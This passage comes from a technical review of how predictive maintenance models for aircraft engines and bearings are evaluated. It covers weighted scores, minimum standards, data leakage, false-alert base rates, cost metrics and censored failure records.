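| 100 | 0.6 | Flight 49 | Flight 8 |

Some averaging helps with the slow fault, but too much delays the alarm. For the sudden fault, any averaging delays the alarm. An airline could run a short and a long filter together, but this would cause more false alarms. High accuracy on noisy data does not show that a method detects faults early. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested bearings that were already damaged and did not measure how long detection took.

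### Adding the properties into one score

An airline that can't have every property at its best has to decide which matter most. Salinas-Camus and colleagues propose a weighted score for this. Stakeholders rate the importance of uncertainty, robustness, interpretability and feasibility from 1 to 5, and the ratings become weights that add up to 1. Engineers measure each model on each property and divide by the best model's result, so the best gets 1. For measures where lower is better, such as error or computing cost, they use the inverse. The score for model M is

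F(M) = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ(M),

where Wᵢ is the weight of property i and Vᵢ(M) is the model's scaled result.

In their example, an airline choosing a model for primary aircraft structures gives uncertainty a weight of 0.35, robustness 0.30, feasibility 0.25 and interpretability 0.10. The published scores are 0.852 for an LSTM, 0.915 for an AHSMM and 0.906 for a Bayesian filter. The inputs are illustrative and differ greatly from the group's own turbofan results. The LSTM's coverage is 0.85 in the example and 0.33 in the tests, and the filter's is 0.90 and 0.17. The arithmetic is also wrong, because the terms printed beside the scores add up to about 0.81, 0.93 and 0.93, which makes the AHSMM and the filter tie for first place.

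The turbofan measurements are a better test of the method. The table below keeps the example's weights and interpretability ratings but uses measured coverage for uncertainty and RMSE on the unfamiliar fault for robustness. Each row uses a different measure of feasibility.

| Measure of feasibility | LSTM | AHSMM | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Time per prediction | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
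| RMSE with two training histories | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The AHSMM comes first in every row, but second place depends on the measure of feasibility. With training time, the particle filter's score is

0.35 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.64.

The filter comes second despite its very low coverage. It gets full marks for feasibility because it trained in 0.02 seconds, while the LSTM gets almost none because it took 8.57 seconds, a difference no airline would care about. If the weight of feasibility rose from 0.25 to just over 0.32 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the filter would come first.

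Scaling by the best model also means that an airline can use the score to rank models but not to judge whether any of them is good enough. The AHSMM gets full marks for robustness with an error of 82 cycles because the other two models did even worse. It also gets full marks for uncertainty, because the score measures coverage but not the width of the intervals.

### Setting a minimum for each property

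The airline can instead set a minimum standard for each property, reject any model that misses one, and use a weighted score to choose among the rest. Salinas-Camus and colleagues recommend calibrating models until coverage is high enough to support decisions, but they don't say how high that is or set any minimums.

Suppose an airline wants to postpone turbofan inspections based on RUL predictions. The table applies four possible standards to the turbofan results. The interval widths are approximate and assume an engine that lasts 200 cycles.

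| Standard | LSTM | AHSMM | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of at least 0.90 | 0.33, fails | 0.97, passes | 0.17, fails |
| Intervals no wider than 60 cycles | 34, passes | 161, fails | 19, passes |
| RMSE of at most 30 cycles on an unfamiliar fault | 94, fails | 82, fails | 110, fails |
| RMSE of at most 45 cycles with two training histories | 60, fails | 39, passes | 132, fails |

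All three models fail, including the AHSMM, which scored 0.99 in two of the three weighted comparisons. Knowing this is more useful than a ranking when the airline is deciding whether to postpone inspections. The airline could set lower standards for choosing which engines get extra inspections, and the AHSMM might meet those.

Minimum standards have weaknesses too. A model with a coverage of 0.89 fails and one with 0.91 passes, even though a test on 16 engines can't reliably tell them apart. The airline should therefore require the lower end of the margin of error to meet the standard, which will usually take more test engines. Someone also has to choose the standards, and setting them too strictly could rule out a model that would have improved on the current inspections.

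The airline can apply some standards to the whole maintenance system instead of the model alone. For example, if a separate detector handles unfamiliar faults, the standard can be the share of those faults it catches before failure. This doesn't help with wide intervals, because a detector can't give the planner a more precise date.

Minimum standards work better than a weighted score when strength in one property can't make up for weakness in another. Fast training doesn't make an overly narrow prediction interval safer, and if a readable model misses a worn fan, the fan stays in service. Once every candidate is safe enough for the decision, a weighted score is reasonable for comparing the remaining differences, such as how much computing each model needs.

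## Whether test results hold for machines in service

An airline that sets minimum standards for a model still has to decide which test results to trust. Researchers have mostly tested models of every type on simulated turbofans or on bearings in laboratory rigs. Good results in these tests can overstate how well a model will work on machines in service.

### What the test machines leave out

C-MAPSS supplies far more engine failures than an airline could collect, but it simplifies how engines age. Its simulated engines all wear out along the same kind of curve, and none has a part replaced partway through its life.

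Researchers also tend to avoid the harder subsets. Ramasso and Saxena's *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (2014) found that only three of forty publications used FD004, and only one of those used its full training and test sets. *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) still reports tests on FD001 alone, to save money, computing and time. *A One-Class Support Vector Machine Calibration Method for Time Series Change Point* (2019) calls the performance of such methods on realistic cases like FD004 "doubtful". Models can also rank differently on the harder subsets, as when LightGBM overtook the transformer.

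Engineers with access to real aircraft also often start with simulations. *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction*, by Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao, tested its models on simulated data from N-CMAPSS and left real aircraft for later, although Goglio is a data engineer at Swiss International Air Lines. None of the original studies in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* demonstrated its model in operation either.

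Real fleet data look very different from test data. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 28,935 flights by Cessna 172s, small aircraft that flight schools use for training. The flights' labels come from maintenance records and cover 36 categories, some with more than 2,000 flights and others with fewer than 15. Most of the variation in the readings had little to do with faults. The differences between healthy and faulty flights were mostly in minor patterns, which engineers could easily discard when they compress data to its main trends.

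Laboratory tests use real bearings, but the damage differs from what usually develops in service. Doubling the load on a ball bearing cuts its rated life to about an eighth, so a rig can wear one out in hours by overloading it. A few hours of overload can't reproduce the effects of years of dirt, ageing lubricant and irregular use. For the widely used data set from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), researchers cut faults into the bearings with electrical sparks instead of waiting for wear. Researchers at Paderborn University found that models trained on the artificial damage in their own data set did poorly on natural damage.

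### The same machine in training and test data

The way researchers divide the data can also make a test misleading. Suppose a network reads windows of 40 cycles. An engine that lasts 200 cycles supplies 161 windows, and neighbouring windows share 39 of their 40 cycles. If researchers assign the windows to training and test sets at random, almost every test window has a near-copy in the training set. The network can then score well by matching a test window to an engine from training and reproducing that engine's failure time. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it would not have in service.

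The official C-MAPSS test set avoids the problem because its engines are separate from the training engines. Researchers who make their own split can keep all the data from each engine on the same side, as in *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling*.

The best measurement of the effect comes from *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies removed leakage by retraining on fewer bearings, so their scores might have fallen just because the models had less variety to learn from. Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random recording with a given fault above one without it, averaged over fault types. Random guessing would score 50%. The ranges in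 the table cover three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network.

| Data set | Unseen bearings | Training bearings under other conditions | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | 54–77% | 87–92% | 99–100% |
| CWRU | 63–64% | 100% | 100% |
| Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% (more severe damage) | 100% |

Changing the load or speed made no difference on the CWRU data as long as the network had trained on the same bearings, although many researchers consider such a change a demanding test. The drop in performance on new bearings was smallest on the Ottawa data, probably because each bearing there appears both healthy and damaged, so recognising the bearing helps less.

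The networks in this experiment used fixed, untuned settings. With tuning and a different split, the best scores on unseen bearings were 80% for Paderborn, 85% for CWRU and 93% for Ottawa. The best CWRU score came from a random forest using hand-designed features; the best deep network scored 75% on the same data set. Leakage can hide an advantage like this because more flexible models are better at memorising individual machines, so a researcher who tested only on bearings seen in training could easily choose the wrong model.

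Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. Seventeen reported scores of 97% or more. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with earlier reviews that found splitting problems in over 90% of papers. However, the makers of the Paderborn data set reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

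### Why most alerts can be false

A test without leakage can still be misleading if faults are much more common in the test set than in service. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy machines. The table shows what happens in 10,000 checks.

| Machines with a fault | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
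| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 200 | Under 5% |

The detector is equally good in every row. On a researcher's balanced test set, 98% of its alerts would be real, but at an airline with ten faults in 10,000 checks, only about 5% would be. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because the detector is right in 98% of the airline's checks, while software that always answered "healthy" would be right in 99.9% while missing every fault.

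A false-alarm rate of 2% is also optimistic for many models. When Vieira and colleagues set their best Paderborn network to catch 90% of inner-ring faults in unseen bearings, it raised false alarms on 24% of the other recordings. At those rates, the airline would get nine true alerts and about 2,400 false ones.

In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. In November, Mwanalushi reported in *Pratt & Whitney's Evolving Approach To Engine Health Data* that the engine maker was expanding its use of health data but still faced challenges.

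In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe a framework for managing thousands of alerts across different aircraft. They write that companies often measure an alert's performance too early or not at all, and that keeping outdated alerts causes fatigue and distrust among operators.

Their solution is to track what operators do with each alert. If operators often reject an alert or let it expire, the engineers examine it more closely and calculate how many of its warnings were correct and how many faults it missed. This is practical for a large catalogue, but it can overlook an alert that operators trust too much. Tracking responses also doesn't reveal faults that trigger no alert, because operators have nothing to reject.

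Published performance figures from airlines and manufacturers are rare and hard to interpret. The software vendor iFactory's *Predictive Maintenance for Aerospace* credits GE Aerospace's models, which run on more than 45,000 engines, with 45% higher detection rates and half the false alerts, but gives no baseline for either figure. Even if the false alerts in the airline example fell by half, from 200 to 100, fewer than one alert in ten would be real.

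### An alert for one valve

Sindewald and colleagues describe one deployment from start to finish. A valve on the Boeing 737 MAX controls the cooling of hot air taken from the engine to keep it below 390°F (199°C). Maintenance warnings about this valve became a leading cause of schedule disruptions across the worldwide fleet. The supplier traced most failures to a torn seal.

For its first alert, Boeing searched full-flight recordings for signs of a tear, but the recordings took one to two days to arrive and process. Boeing then moved the same detection method to software on the aircraft, which could send an alert immediately. Meanwhile, the supplier redesigned the valve, and failures fell sharply. Boeing is now switching the alerts off for operators who report installing the new valve. Those operators want an alert for the new valve too, but its failures have no single clear cause, and Boeing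 expects to need motor current measurements that the aircraft does not yet transmit.

Boeing found the alert useful enough to develop a faster version, which is better evidence that an alert is useful than a low error on simulated engines. But the engineers give no detection or false-alarm rates, so another company could not use the case to judge its own model. The alert also depended on knowing exactly which part was tearing, and most RUL models don't have that information.

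### Judging a model by the cost of its decisions

If the aim is cheaper and safer maintenance, researchers can measure cost and safety directly. Companies already consider cost. Christian Keller of the engine company MTU says in Aviation Maintenance's *Predictive Engine Maintenance* that there is now more emphasis on making workshop visits as cost-effective as possible, and Boeing uses cost to set minimum performance requirements for an alert. Researchers have been slower to consider cost, and Ramasso and Saxena's 2014 table of the measures researchers had used on C-MAPSS includes no cost measure.

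In 2024, Kamariotis and colleagues proposed a metric based on the long-run maintenance cost per unit of time. It compares the cost of following a model's predictions with the cost if every prediction were perfect. The result depends on both the model and the planner's rule for acting on its predictions.

A small example shows why both matter. Suppose an airline has ten engines and two models:

- Model A is exactly right about nine engines and predicts 40 cycles too many for the tenth. Its RMSE is 12.6 cycles.
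- Model B predicts 15 cycles too few for five engines and 15 too many for the other five. Its RMSE is 15 cycles.

Each unused cycle costs €1,000, and each failure in service adds €400,000. The planner replaces every engine a fixed number of cycles before its predicted failure. Replacing an engine at the very end of its life still counts as in time.

| Safety margin (cycles) | Extra cost with model A | Extra cost with model B |
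|---|---|---|
| 0 | €400,000 | €2,075,000 |
| 15 | €535,000 | €150,000 |
| 40 | €360,000 | €400,000 |

Model B is less accurate than model A, but it costs less than half as much when each is used with its best margin. A planner can correct for model B's moderate errors with a 15-cycle margin. To protect against model A's one large error, the planner has to waste 40 cycles on each of the other nine engines.

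The ranking also depends on the prices. If a failure added only €100,000, model A with no margin would be cheapest. Researchers should therefore report results for several cost ratios and choose the margin using engines outside the test set. Where a failure could kill people, cost should decide only between options that already meet the airline's safety standard.

### Why the true answer stays hidden

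Calculating either RMSE or maintenance cost requires knowing when each engine would have failed. Researchers know this for simulated engines, but airlines usually replace parts before they fail, which Boeing presents as a benefit of its alerts.

When a part is replaced before it fails, its record gives only a minimum for its life, and statisticians call the record censored. Ignoring censored records biases the results. Suppose an airline replaces every valve after 600 flights, and four out of ten fail earlier, after 300, 400, 500 and 560 flights. Those four lasted 440 flights on average. The other six lasted at least 600, so the average for all ten must be at least 536. If the risk of failure were the same on every flight, the best estimate of the average would be 1,340. Survival analysis, which handles censored records, can use all ten valves, but the result depends heavily on an assumption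 about what happens after flight 600.

A successful model makes the record even less representative. Once mechanics act on its alerts, most of the failures that still happen are ones it missed. Judging the model only on those failures would make it look useless, and retraining it only on them would leave out the faults it used to catch.

Workshop inspections can't always show whether an alert was right. An interviewee in Air International (2023) warns that removing parts early may lead to more "no fault found" reports, because the workshop cannot yet detect the problem. Such a report could mean that the alert was false or that it came very early.

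Even when inspections give clear answers, evidence accumulates slowly. If an airline makes 100 checks a day and finds one fault in every 1,000 checks, it needs 1,000 days to collect 100 faults. If the model catches 95 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The airline also has to continue its regular inspections during that time, as it would to gather evidence for a maintenance credit.

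Operators can collect this evidence faster by letting some parts run to failure where a failure is cheap and harmless, such as a conveyor bearing with a spare beside it. They can't do this with a bearing in an aircraft engine. The machine may also change before an airline has enough evidence. For example, after three years of collecting faults on the original 737 MAX valve, an airline might have a reliable detection rate for that valve but no longer use it.
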